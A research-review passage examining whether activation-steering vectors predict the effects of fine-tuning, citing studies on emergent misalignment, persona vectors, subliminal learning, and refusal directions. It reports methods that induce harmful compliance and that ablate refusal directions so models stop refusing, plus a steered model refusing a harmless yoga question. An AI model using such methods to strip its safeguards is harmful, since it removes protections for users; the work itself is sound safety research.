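Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a model on insecure code, averaged the resulting shift in its activations at each layer, and added these averages to the original model as steering vectors.

On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful and coherent answers 0% of the time before fine-tuning, 19.8% afterward, and 23.3% with steering. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 2.2%, 0.6% and 20.5%. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect.

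Steering did more harm than the fine-tuning it came from, so it can't be a faithful copy of that fine-tuning. The steering dose was three times the average shift, applied at several layers. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, a dose equal to the average shift gave only 0.32% harmful answers, while 2.5 times the shift gave 37.4%. At five times, the text was mostly incoherent and the rate of harmful answers fell to zero.

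The result at one times the average shift is the most relevant to the forecast. Steering at this strength moves activations as far as fine-tuning does on average, but the fine-tuned model gives far more harmful answers than the steered model. Averaging may have removed changes that vary from prompt to prompt, or fine-tuning may have changed later layers too. Part of the gap could also arise because Cao and colleagues steered only the prompt and the first few tokens of each answer.

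Even a perfect match would not support a forecast if the steering vector was computed from the fine-tuning shift itself. Suppose the caution team fine-tunes its model and uses the average shift in activations as its steering vector, v. The cosine between v and the shift is then 1, whatever training did, because they are the same vector. This test therefore cannot disprove claim 2, that fine-tuning moves activations along the steering direction.

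If adding v to the original model makes it cautious, its later layers already responded to v before fine-tuning, which supports claim 3. But this doesn't show that the team could have identified v in advance. Suppose 100 different directions could each make the model cautious, and the team finds one before training, but training uses one of the other 99. Adding the direction that training used would still make the original model cautious, even though the team's forecast was wrong.

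The vectors in these experiments differ in whether a team could have computed them before fine-tuning:

| Vector | What researchers compute it from | Available before fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast vector for a codename | The original model's activations on "London" and "City 12345" | Yes |
| Misalignment direction | The tuned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers | No |
| Adapter's output vector b | The trained LoRA weights | No |
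| Average shift | The tuned model's activations minus the original's | No |

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) includes an example with vectors of both kinds. It studied caving, which means giving in to a misleading cue in the prompt. The researchers measured the average shift in activations from Llama-3.1-8B to a fine-tuned version of it on multiple-choice prompts that contained no cue. Adding this shift to the original model at layer 12 raised its rate of caving from 18% to 87%.

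They built a second vector without any fine-tuning, by placing eight turns of ordinary dialogue before each prompt and measuring how the original model's activations changed. Adding this vector raised caving to 53% at layer 12 and 62% at layer 14, while a random vector of about the same length had no effect. So before fine-tuning began, a team could have found a direction that produced much of the effect.

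The study also shows that a high cosine between two directions doesn't guarantee similar steering effects. The shift that fine-tuning caused on prompts that weren't multiple-choice had a cosine of about 0.7 with the first vector, but steering with that shift raised caving only to 28%.

### Vectors fixed before training

To test claim 2 fairly, researchers have to fix the vector before fine-tuning, then check whether activations have moved along it. One researcher did this in 2024 with honesty in Llama-2-13B-chat. He derived an honesty vector from pairs of true and false statements, and confirmed that adding or subtracting it made the model more or less honest. He then fine-tuned the same attention matrices in two ways. The first used a loss that rewarded activations for pointing along the vector, or against it. The second trained the model to give right or wrong answers, using an ordinary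 loss on its text.

A model trained toward dishonesty with the first method had activations that pointed strongly against the honesty vector, starting at the target layer and a few tokens before its answer. The model trained on text showed no such pattern, although it was much better at calling true statements false and false ones true. Steering with the honesty vector had also worked for this behavior.

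This is the clearest failure of claim 2 among these experiments, but it comes from a single small experiment. The vector was also imprecise. With some statements, steering toward dishonesty made the model answer "False" more often rather than lie, so a model that had learned to give wrong answers on a true-or-false task might not have relied much on that direction. On morally ambiguous questions, which were unlike the training data, the models trained along the vector changed more than those trained on text.

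Persona vectors give a more favorable result. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Lambert (2026) describes the procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given a description of a trait, a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The target model answers questions under both, and the persona vector is the difference in means between the two sets of answers. The researchers compute this vector at every layer and keep the one that steers best, all without needing a fine-tuned model.

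Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on various datasets and found a strong correlation between how far activations had shifted along a persona vector and how strongly the tuned model showed the trait. We would expect this correlation if claim 2 were true, but it doesn't establish the claim. Suppose three fine-tunes each move activations by a distance of 10, with shifts along the vector of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and trait scores of 10, 20 and 30. The correlation is perfect, yet the cosines between the full shifts and the vector are only 0.01 to 0.03, so nearly all the movement is in other directions. The correlation also doesn't show that the trait depends on the vector. Testing that would require removing the vector from the tuned models.

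Other work suggests the vectors are stable enough for this kind of measurement. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B still steer the finished chat model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a fixed set of trait directions to track a model's drift across checkpoints, with the aim of detecting misalignment before training ends.

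Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, measured such drift in a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. They fine-tuned it on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four domains, the model also shifted further along persona vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism as the training answers became more wrong.

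The vectors were less useful for predicting misalignment from the training data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 facts from recent news and trained the model on a false version of each, using two kinds of dataset. The first came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the second described a world in which the falsehood was true. Training on the first kind produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. But in the original model, activations from both kinds lay about equally far along every persona vector.

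A better predictor of misalignment was how strongly the tuned model still represented the true fact, as measured by a linear probe. For the first kind of dataset, the probe reading correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The persona vectors seem to have detected that the data were false, but whether the model came to represent the falsehood as true depended on how the data presented it. The probe reading can't serve as a forecast either, because it comes from the tuned model.

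The strongest support for the forecast comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave a model a system prompt such as "You love cats", had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those numbers. The copy also came to prefer cats. Before training, the researchers had computed a vector from the change the system prompt caused in the original model's activations.

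As training went on, the copy's activations shifted more and more along this vector. When the training numbers were written without the prompt, the cosine stayed near 0.1. To test whether the trait depended on the shift, the researchers reset the trained copy's component along the average shift to its value in the original model. This removed more than half of the preference.

The researchers then compared steering with fine-tuning for 16 animals, a nearly direct test of the forecast. The better an animal's vector steered the original model, the more strongly the fine-tuned copy tended to prefer that animal (rank correlation 0.75). The vectors for four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had no steering effect, and fine-tuning produced no new preference for those animals either. The peacock vector steered well, but the preference appeared only when the researchers trained for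 10 epochs instead of two.

The setup makes this result more likely. The system prompt acts much like an added vector, so the training data came from a model that was, in effect, already being steered, and a model that learns to imitate that data also learns to imitate the steering. The caution team's examples would probably come from people or from another model, so they would not reflect the team's vector in this way.

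The result also depended on the training method. In all three models that Blank and colleagues tested, full fine-tuning failed to transfer the preference, although LoRA succeeded. With LoRA, the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, mattered too. Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately, installed the trait, while plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without installing it. Steering the original model would have given the same result before either run, so it could not have predicted which run would shift the model along the steering vector.

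## Blocking the direction while the model is trained

Measuring how fine-tuning moved a model's activations shows which directions training used, but not whether it could have produced the same behavior using others. Researchers can test this by blocking a direction during training. Suppose the caution team ablates its steering direction v from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The tuned model should not become cautious if learning caution depends on v, but it should if gradient descent can produce caution another way during the training run.

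Blocking v during training is a stronger test than comparing directions. A cosine can be low because two vectors contain different inert parts, or high because they share features unrelated to caution. Blocking avoids both problems. It also differs from ablating v after training. In the earlier example where caution is a + b, with a along v, ablating v after ordinary training removes half the caution. But if the team blocks v from the start, training can set b to 2 and make the model fully cautious, which shows that v contributed to caution after ordinary training but wasn't necessary for learning it.

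Blocking a direction can also prevent a behavior just by disrupting training. The team therefore needs to repeat the run with a random direction ablated instead, and to show that the blocked model can still learn other things.

### A subspace fixed before training

Nadaf ran this test on emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using directions computed from the original model. The model first answered 48 prompts, 12 each on medicine, finance, sports and code, under a neutral system prompt. It then read each answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as carefully cautious. Since the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations over its tokens reflected the description of the writer.

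Nadaf averaged these differences over each answer and kept the four directions that accounted for most of them. The four domains gave similar subspaces, with an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The interventions used a version computed separately at layers 18, 24 and 30, which Nadaf saved before fine-tuning began. Ablating the subspace means removing the component along all four directions. The fine-tuning data consisted of narrow bad advice, and the results were as follows:

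| Intervention | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% of answers misaligned | |
| Ablate the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Add the subspace to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Ablate the subspace only after fine-tuning | 36% of the misalignment gone | None gone with a random subspace |
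| Remove the subspace from the weight gradient | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% with an unfiltered gradient |

When the subspace was blocked throughout training, the model gave no misaligned answers to any of the 83 groups of test questions, and its answers became more coherent. The subspace overlapped with a known direction for assistant-like behavior, so the block might have worked by changing assistant-like behavior in general. But when Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, the rate of misaligned answers was still 0.0%.

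Adding the subspace to the original model produced 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% misaligned answers as the steering strength increased, with at least 98% of answers coherent. So later layers already responded to the subspace before fine-tuning, as claim 3 requires. The result of blocking the subspace during training supports claim 2, that fine-tuning moves activations along the steering direction, more directly than a cosine similarity would. A forecast based on this subspace would have performed well.

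Ablating the subspace only after training leaves about two-thirds of the misalignment, which is harder to explain if the subspace is necessary for learning the behavior. Perhaps the subspace is necessary early in training, and fine-tuning later builds other ways to produce the behavior. In that case, fine-tuning would have done more than reweight existing directions. But ablation during generation may also be a weaker intervention than ablation during training, and the experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

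### Why blocking the weight gradient did nothing

The last row of the table seems to contradict the rest. Nadaf removed the subspace from the gradient of the matrices that write to the residual stream, so their updates could not write along it, but the model still became just as misaligned. If training depends on the subspace, one might expect the weight updates to point along it.

Fine-tuning can increase the activations' component along v even if no weight update writes along v. A matrix W with input x writes the amount v·(Wx) along v, so fine-tuning can increase this amount by changing W or x. Suppose an early layer learns to write 1 along some direction u, at right angles to v, and the original weights of a later layer turn that into 3 along v. Filtering the weight updates doesn't prevent this, but ablating v from the activations removes the 3 regardless of its source.

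Ablation also blocks the training signal. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the ablated activation, the gradient that reaches the original activation is

g − v(v·g).

This has no component along v. Earlier layers therefore get no signal at that point telling them to write more or less along it.

The example with u is still reweighting, but a researcher who looked for v only in the weight updates would wrongly conclude that training had used something other than v. Real updates are consistent with this example. In misaligned models released by other researchers, only 0.3% of the weight change wrote along the subspace, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment.

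Nadaf also tried blocking the weight directions that those models' updates did use. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell more than three times as far as with a random block, but the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. So intervening on the weights was less effective than intervening on the activations. The comparison isn't exact, because the activation experiments trained seven kinds of matrix and the gradient experiments only two.

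### The narrow behavior vanished too

Blocking the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Its score for the narrow behavior fell from 0.902 to 0. This makes the result less informative about why a narrow lesson spreads in emergent misalignment, because the model never learned the lesson. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser in one domain may already be part of what the subspace represents.

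The same outcome would be less of a problem for the caution team, because the narrow behavior is what they want to forecast. If blocking v prevents it, that supports the forecast. They would still have to show that the blocked model can learn something else. Nadaf fine-tuned a blocked model on harmless data, and it scored perfectly on the trained behavior. But that score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so a model could score perfectly by behaving well without having learned anything new.

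The random control also has a weakness. It removed the same number of directions, but probably much less of the model's activity, because activations vary little along most directions. A fairer control would ablate an unrelated but equally active subspace. The experiment covers only one model and one training method, LoRA.

### A block that spares the narrow skill

Casademunt and colleagues introduced this kind of intervention in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They used principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders to look for interpretable directions, and ablated the unwanted ones throughout training. Drake and Eberstadt report that this cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. However, Nadaf notes that choosing the directions required a model that fine-tuning had already made misaligned, so the directions could not have been used to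 forecast the effect of that fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version on Qwen2.5-32B. During LoRA training on insecure code, they ablated a single misalignment direction in a group of late layers. They had computed this direction from a tuned model's answers. They then tested the models with the ablation switched off. Over three runs, an average of 1.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 5.0% when they ablated a random direction and 5.1% with no ablation.

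The models also kept most of the narrow skill. In one run, 8.0% of their code was insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random control. So most of the broad misalignment depended on the direction, but learning to write insecure code did not. The remaining misalignment (1.2%) may have arisen in another way.

Their explanation is that the direction offered an easy way to lower the training loss. Before fine-tuning, pushing the 32B model's activations toward it made insecure code easier to predict, while a random direction had almost no effect. In the 7B model, the corresponding direction did not lower the loss, and LoRA training on the same data produced little misalignment. Each measurement comes from a single run, but they point to a factor that steering tests don't measure, which is how a direction affects the loss on the training data. Gradient descent responds to that effect, and a direction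 can change behavior a lot without reducing the loss.

One of their vectors, a persona vector for evil that they computed from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before fine-tuning, shows how the forecast could fail for this reason. Adding it to that model made 11.5% of answers misaligned, while adding a random vector produced none. LoRA training on insecure code moved the instruct model's activations slightly away from the vector, with a cosine of −0.04, although under the steering forecast misaligned fine-tunes should move along it. The same training moved the base model's activations toward the vector, with a cosine of 0.11.

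Ablating the vector from a model already trained on bad medical advice didn't help either. Misalignment was 21.0% before and 27.3% after, while ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced it to 10.1%. This is weak evidence about what training depended on, because the ablation came after training and acted only at the last layer.

### Adding, subtracting and ablating

Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in their 2025 work on persona vectors. To stop a model from becoming sycophantic, they add the sycophancy vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterward. With the vector added, the model already fits sycophantic training data, so fine-tuning changes the weights less.

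A small example shows why this might work, and why subtracting the vector might do the opposite. Suppose the training loss is lowest when later layers receive a component of 2 along v, and the untrained model produces 0. Gradient descent on this component alone gives the following results:

| Intervention during training | Component the weights learn to produce | What later layers receive during training |
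|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Add 2v | 0 | 2 |
| Subtract 2v | 4 | 2 |
| Ablate v | 0 | 0 |

When the researchers switch the intervention off, only the middle column remains. Adding the vector has prevented the change, and subtracting it has doubled the change. Ablation also leaves the component at 0, but it does so by making the loss independent of what the weights produce along v, so there is nothing to compensate for.

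Drake and Eberstadt found this reversal in practice. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while subtracting its misalignment direction, then removed the steering and tested the model. Average misalignment over three runs was 49.7%, compared with 24.2% without steering during training. For Qwen2.5-32B, the averages were 28.4% and 19.2%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered misalignment in both models, so general disruption does not explain the increase.

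The example with v probably leaves something out. Subtracting more should call for more compensation, but in the one 32B run with two doses, the smaller dose gave 33.5% misaligned answers and the larger one 31.3%. Drake and Eberstadt think the explanation depends on the training data. For insecure code, they think the direction is a shortcut, and that the model learns a solution specific to the code when the shortcut is removed. For bad medical advice, they think the direction is part of a solution spread across many weights, so training compensates when the direction is opposed.

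Their own experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the ablation runs used LoRA on insecure code and the subtraction runs used full fine-tuning on medical advice. Nadaf's result supports the explanation based on the operation, since ablation also prevented misalignment from bad advice, but that experiment used LoRA on a model of a different size. A proper comparison would ablate and subtract the same direction in separate runs, training the same model on the same data.

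### When the trait is learned anyway

If fine-tuning learned a trait only by moving along its persona vector, a large enough dose of preventative steering should leave nothing to learn. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested doses from 0 to 3 on three instruction-tuned models, using training data for sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, fine-tuning raised these traits to between 89% and 100%. At the largest dose, much of each trait remained:

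| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Subtracting the vectors from the original models, with no fine-tuning, reduced both traits to below 6%, although for hallucination in Llama it also made many answers incoherent. So a vector can control a trait well, yet a model fine-tuned with that vector applied can still learn much of the trait. Training may have used other directions. Alternatively, the steering may have been too weak or applied at a poorly chosen layer, since the researchers steered at only one layer and ran each condition once.

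The hallucination vector had a larger effect on compliance with harmful requests than on hallucination. After fine-tuning on hallucination data, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72.3% of the harmful requests in a standard test. With the strongest preventative steering during training, compliance fell to 4.4%, while hallucination stayed at 77.3%. The vector evidently interacts with refusal as well as hallucination. So if blocking a direction prevents a behavior, that doesn't prove the direction specifically represents that behavior.

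The evidence that training can use other directions is clearer when the block is a penalty added to the training loss rather than a full ablation. Nadaf cites two examples. When Chen and colleagues penalized movement along a trait's direction, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized a set of features linked to misalignment, the misalignment came back in a second pass through the data. Nadaf's full ablation remained effective after a second pass, so whether training can use other directions may depend on how much of the relevant subspace the block covers.

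### A steering edit that outlasts its effect

Researchers can also build steering into the weights and then see what further training does to it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* tested this with a direction v for brevity, found by contrasting prompts that asked for very brief summaries with prompts that invited long answers. The researchers amplified the direction by adding vvᵀW, scaled by a strength chosen for each layer, to each matrix W that writes to the residual stream. They then fine-tuned all the weights on OpenOrca, a general dataset of instructions and answers that was not chosen to oppose the edit. The table gives the average length in tokens of answers to prompts that asked for a brief summary.

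| Model | Original | After the edit | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 |

The three Llama models' responses stayed short, while SOLAR's returned to their original length and Qwen's went most of the way back. In every model, including SOLAR and Qwen, training reversed at most 0.1% of the edit, measured by how strongly the edited matrices wrote along v.

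Across all the paper's experiments, which included a second behavior and reinforcement learning, training changed what the matrices wrote along v about 2.9 times as much as what they wrote along a random direction. But those changes were nearly at right angles to the ones that would have reversed the edit.

The researchers conclude that the behavior returned through other pathways, though they did not trace any. SOLAR may still be using the brevity direction. Suppose the edit raises what a matrix writes along v from 1 to 1.5 per unit of some input feature. If further training reduces that feature from 1 to 2/3, the matrix writes 1 again, even though the edit is still fully in place. As with Nadaf's weight gradients, looking only at what the matrices write along v would miss the change.

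SOLAR might also have become wordier for reasons unrelated to the edit. Fine-tuning an unedited SOLAR on OpenOrca and measuring the length of its answers would test this, but the paper's controls for brevity covered only reinforcement learning. If the unedited model's answers grew to 220 tokens, the edit would still be shortening them by over 40%.

The researchers expect that the original direction no longer controls a behavior that has come back in this way. They could test this by measuring how far SOLAR's activations lie along v before and after the further training, and by steering the retrained model along v again.

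## Is refusal in chat models carried by one direction?

People who argue that post-training acts through a single direction usually cite refusal. In each of 13 chat models, Arditi and colleagues found one direction that controlled refusal. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Developers had aligned some by preference optimization and others by ordinary fine-tuning, so the result does not depend on a single training recipe.

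For each model, the researchers computed candidate vectors at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, then chose one using 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts. A good candidate had to prevent refusals when ablated, cause them when added, and otherwise change the model little. In tests on new prompts, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests without intervention, and ablating the direction made them refuse far fewer. Adding the vector at one layer made them refuse requests from a set of 100 harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The intervention was modest, since adding the vector at its original length only shifts the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones.

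So the direction was both necessary and sufficient, at least for refusing harmful requests. But all 13 models had already learned to refuse. Both tests would have given the same results if training had built the direction from nothing, so we can't use the study to predict what training will do. Also, a search that keeps the best direction can't show that this direction is the only one.

### Several directions that each control refusal

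Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They trained vectors by gradient descent to meet much the same conditions that Arditi and colleagues had used for selection. Then they looked for whole regions of such vectors, which they call cones:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0.

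The vectors b₁ to b_N are orthogonal, and every mixture r of them should control refusal. The coefficients cannot be negative because the opposite of a refusal direction would weaken refusal. Every tested model had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

Orthogonal directions can still belong to one mechanism, because a later layer may turn activity along one into activity along the other. When the researchers trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

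They still found several directions that met this condition. Each new direction had less effect than the ones before it, but their effects added up. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together reduced refusal more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. That would be surprising if the directions were all versions of one mechanism.

These vectors were trained, so they might work through routes the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues found that changing the prompt's text could make the first independent direction much less active, so input does affect it, unlike the neuron in Makelov and colleagues' example, which no input activates. The researchers also trained all the directions on the same target texts, which they had generated by steering with the difference in means, so the search may have missed other kinds of refusal.

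If refusal is carried by a cone of directions, it is harder to test claim 2, that fine-tuning moves activations along the steering direction. If a team steers with one basis vector, b₁, and training strengthens an orthogonal one, b₂, the cosine between the steering vector and the shift is zero, even though fine-tuning has only reweighted existing directions. Comparing the shift with the whole subspace the cone spans would be fairer.

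### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A model might refuse because it classifies a request as harmful, or because something triggers the words of a refusal directly. Arditi and colleagues' contrast between harmful and harmless prompts does not separate these causes, since their models refused nearly all of the harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that models accepted and harmless requests that they refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, so accepted harmful requests lay near refused harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, including the template tokens that follow the instruction, activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

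Computing a direction at each position gives one vector for harmfulness and one for refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so an ordinary steering test would not distinguish them.

A follow-up question does. The researchers described a request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No":

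| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No |

The second row is more informative than the first. With the cake, an unchanged "No" could mean that the refusal vector did nothing. With the bomb, the same vector produces a wrong "No", as if it were pushing the model toward negative words whatever the question. Discussing their own summary of the work, the researchers accept that this refusal is shallow, and that "refusal direction" describes what the vector does more than what it represents.

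Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, which reversed the behavior but hardly changed the internal judgment of harm. This fits poorly with the steering forecast, because steering along the harmfulness vector affects refusal, yet training that removed refusal barely changed the activity along that vector. Presumably training either changed how later layers used the judgment of harm, which would be repurposing, or acted on the refusal signal later in the model. On their project page, they report that the refusal signal also changed little, which would favor repurposing, but the paper's abstract mentions only harmfulness.

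Harmfulness may have several directions. Zhao and colleagues found that its direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* followed the directions for such categories through the training of Olmo 3 7B and found that they shared a structured space but did not converge into one.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are harmless but impossible, incomplete or outside their competence. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, requests that treat the model as a person, and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs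 were close to orthogonal. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

The researchers then added each direction while three models answered 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. They had chosen the prompts so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful ones and exactly half of the harmless ones. In a separate test, they ablated each direction and counted how many of each model's usual refusals of harmful prompts disappeared. The ranges below cover the 11 directions.

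| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, one direction added | 92–100% | 65–100% | 50–97% |
| Harmless prompts refused, one direction added | 93–100% | 70–100% | 47–100% |
| Refusals removed, one direction ablated | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| Refusals removed, mixed direction ablated | 81% | 70% | 87% |

The low figures for Llama and Qwen in the first two rows come from the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect in Qwen. The other ten directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused, but how the model refused varied by direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

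Some of this agreement comes from steering so strongly that the models refused almost everything, including harmless prompts. Any two vectors that push refusal to 100% will look equivalent. When Joad and colleagues steered less strongly, the directions for non-safety categories took effect a little more gradually, but all of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

Ablation gave less uniform results. Ablating most single directions removed few refusals, while ablating a mixed direction, computed from prompts of all 11 kinds, removed most of them. In another breakdown, ablating the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left 30% to 50% of the other kinds. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where ablating the same direction removed only 2% to 14% of refusals, so the exact rates are less reliable than the contrast with the mixed direction.

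### One control with several components

Adding vectors makes refusal look simple and ablating them makes it look complicated. Both can be true of the same model. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of two parts of equal length at right angles: a core c that all categories share, and a part of its own that affects only the wording. For two categories with parts a and b, the directions are c + a and c + b, and their cosine is

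1/(√2·√2) = 0.5,

about what Joad and colleagues measured. Suppose also that the model refuses when activity along c is high enough.

Adding either direction raises c by the same amount, so both cause refusal equally well and only the style differs. Now ablate c + a. On a prompt of the first kind, whose activation is c + a, nothing remains. On a prompt of the second kind, whose activation is c + b, ablation subtracts half of c + a and leaves

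½c − ½a + b.

Half the core remains, and that may be enough for the model to refuse. If we instead average the directions of 11 such categories, their separate parts mostly cancel and the result is nearly c. Ablating this average removes the core completely from prompts in any of the 11 categories. This matches the last two rows of the table. It may also help explain why one direction worked for Arditi and colleagues, since they drew their harmful prompts from four datasets and tested only refusals of harmful requests.

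There is some direct evidence that different kinds of refusal share a core set of features. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama to find features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small set of features recurred across all 11 categories. A larger set appeared in only one or a few categories, and these features often matched a particular style or subject. Steering with a category's top ten features reproduced the general rise in refusal, while steering with randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

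The example leaves out the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, which suggest that refusal has more than one core. It also describes only models that already refuse. A team could find a vector that controls refusal, confirm its effect at several steering strengths, and still not know whether training would strengthen the core, the part specific to one category, or something else.

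### How the direction moves under further training

Fine-tuning can change the refusal direction even when the training data are unrelated to refusal. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten epochs on logic problems and general dialogue. At several checkpoints they recomputed the direction as the difference in mean activations between malicious and benign prompts. Its cosine similarity to the original direction kept falling, with the largest drop in the first epoch. In the Llama models, the drift tended to be larger in later layers. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but still strong near the output.

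Such fine-tuning often makes models less safe, and the researchers suspected the drift. They tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + α · Σ |r·h_now − r·h_before|.

Here r is the original refusal direction, and the sum covers every layer and every token the model is learning to produce. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the direction drifted less and the model stayed safer, with no loss in task performance. With α at 1 or 2, the model was safer still but learned the task less well. This is evidence that the change in the direction contributes to the loss of safety, but the penalty acts on how active the old direction is, not directly on where the new one points. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model became less safe because the direction rotated or because harmful prompts stopped activating it.

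Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured the two separately while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just ten harmful examples. They started from a refusal cone in the original model, with basis vectors as the columns of B₀. To measure activity, they projected the activations on harmful prompts onto B₀. To measure rotation, they estimated a new basis B_t from the tuned model and computed

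drift = 1 − (1/k)‖B₀ᵀB_t‖_*,

where k is the number of basis vectors. The double bars with the star add up the matrix's singular values, which here are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. If two planes share one axis and their other axes are 60 degrees apart, for instance, the drift is 1 − (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

With both LoRA and ReFT, activity in the original refusal subspace fell and the subspace rotated, so fine-tuning did more than turn down existing directions. The share of the task gradient inside the refusal subspace also rose, and all these changes correlated with the rise in harmful answers. Quantities that change steadily through one short run will correlate whatever the cause, so an intervention is better evidence. When Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained ReFT edits with a penalty on any movement inside the original subspace, models from three families stayed about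 as safe as before fine-tuning.

Later training does not always move the direction much. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared the released checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. From supervised fine-tuning through preference optimization and reinforcement learning, the refusal direction stayed closely aligned with that of the final model. (Whether a base model's refusal direction survives post-training is a separate question.)

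Drift on unrelated data means the caution team needs another control. If the caution direction moves when they fine-tune for caution, they should check how far it moves when they train the same model on something else.

### How the training data shape refusal

How developers train a model to refuse also affects the direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimization.

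In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training on reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also measured the strength of the signal at each layer by dividing the length of the difference in means by the average length of the activations. In Llama and Qwen, this ratio peaked in layers 22 to 30 after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, but rose only gradually through the network after training on reasoning.

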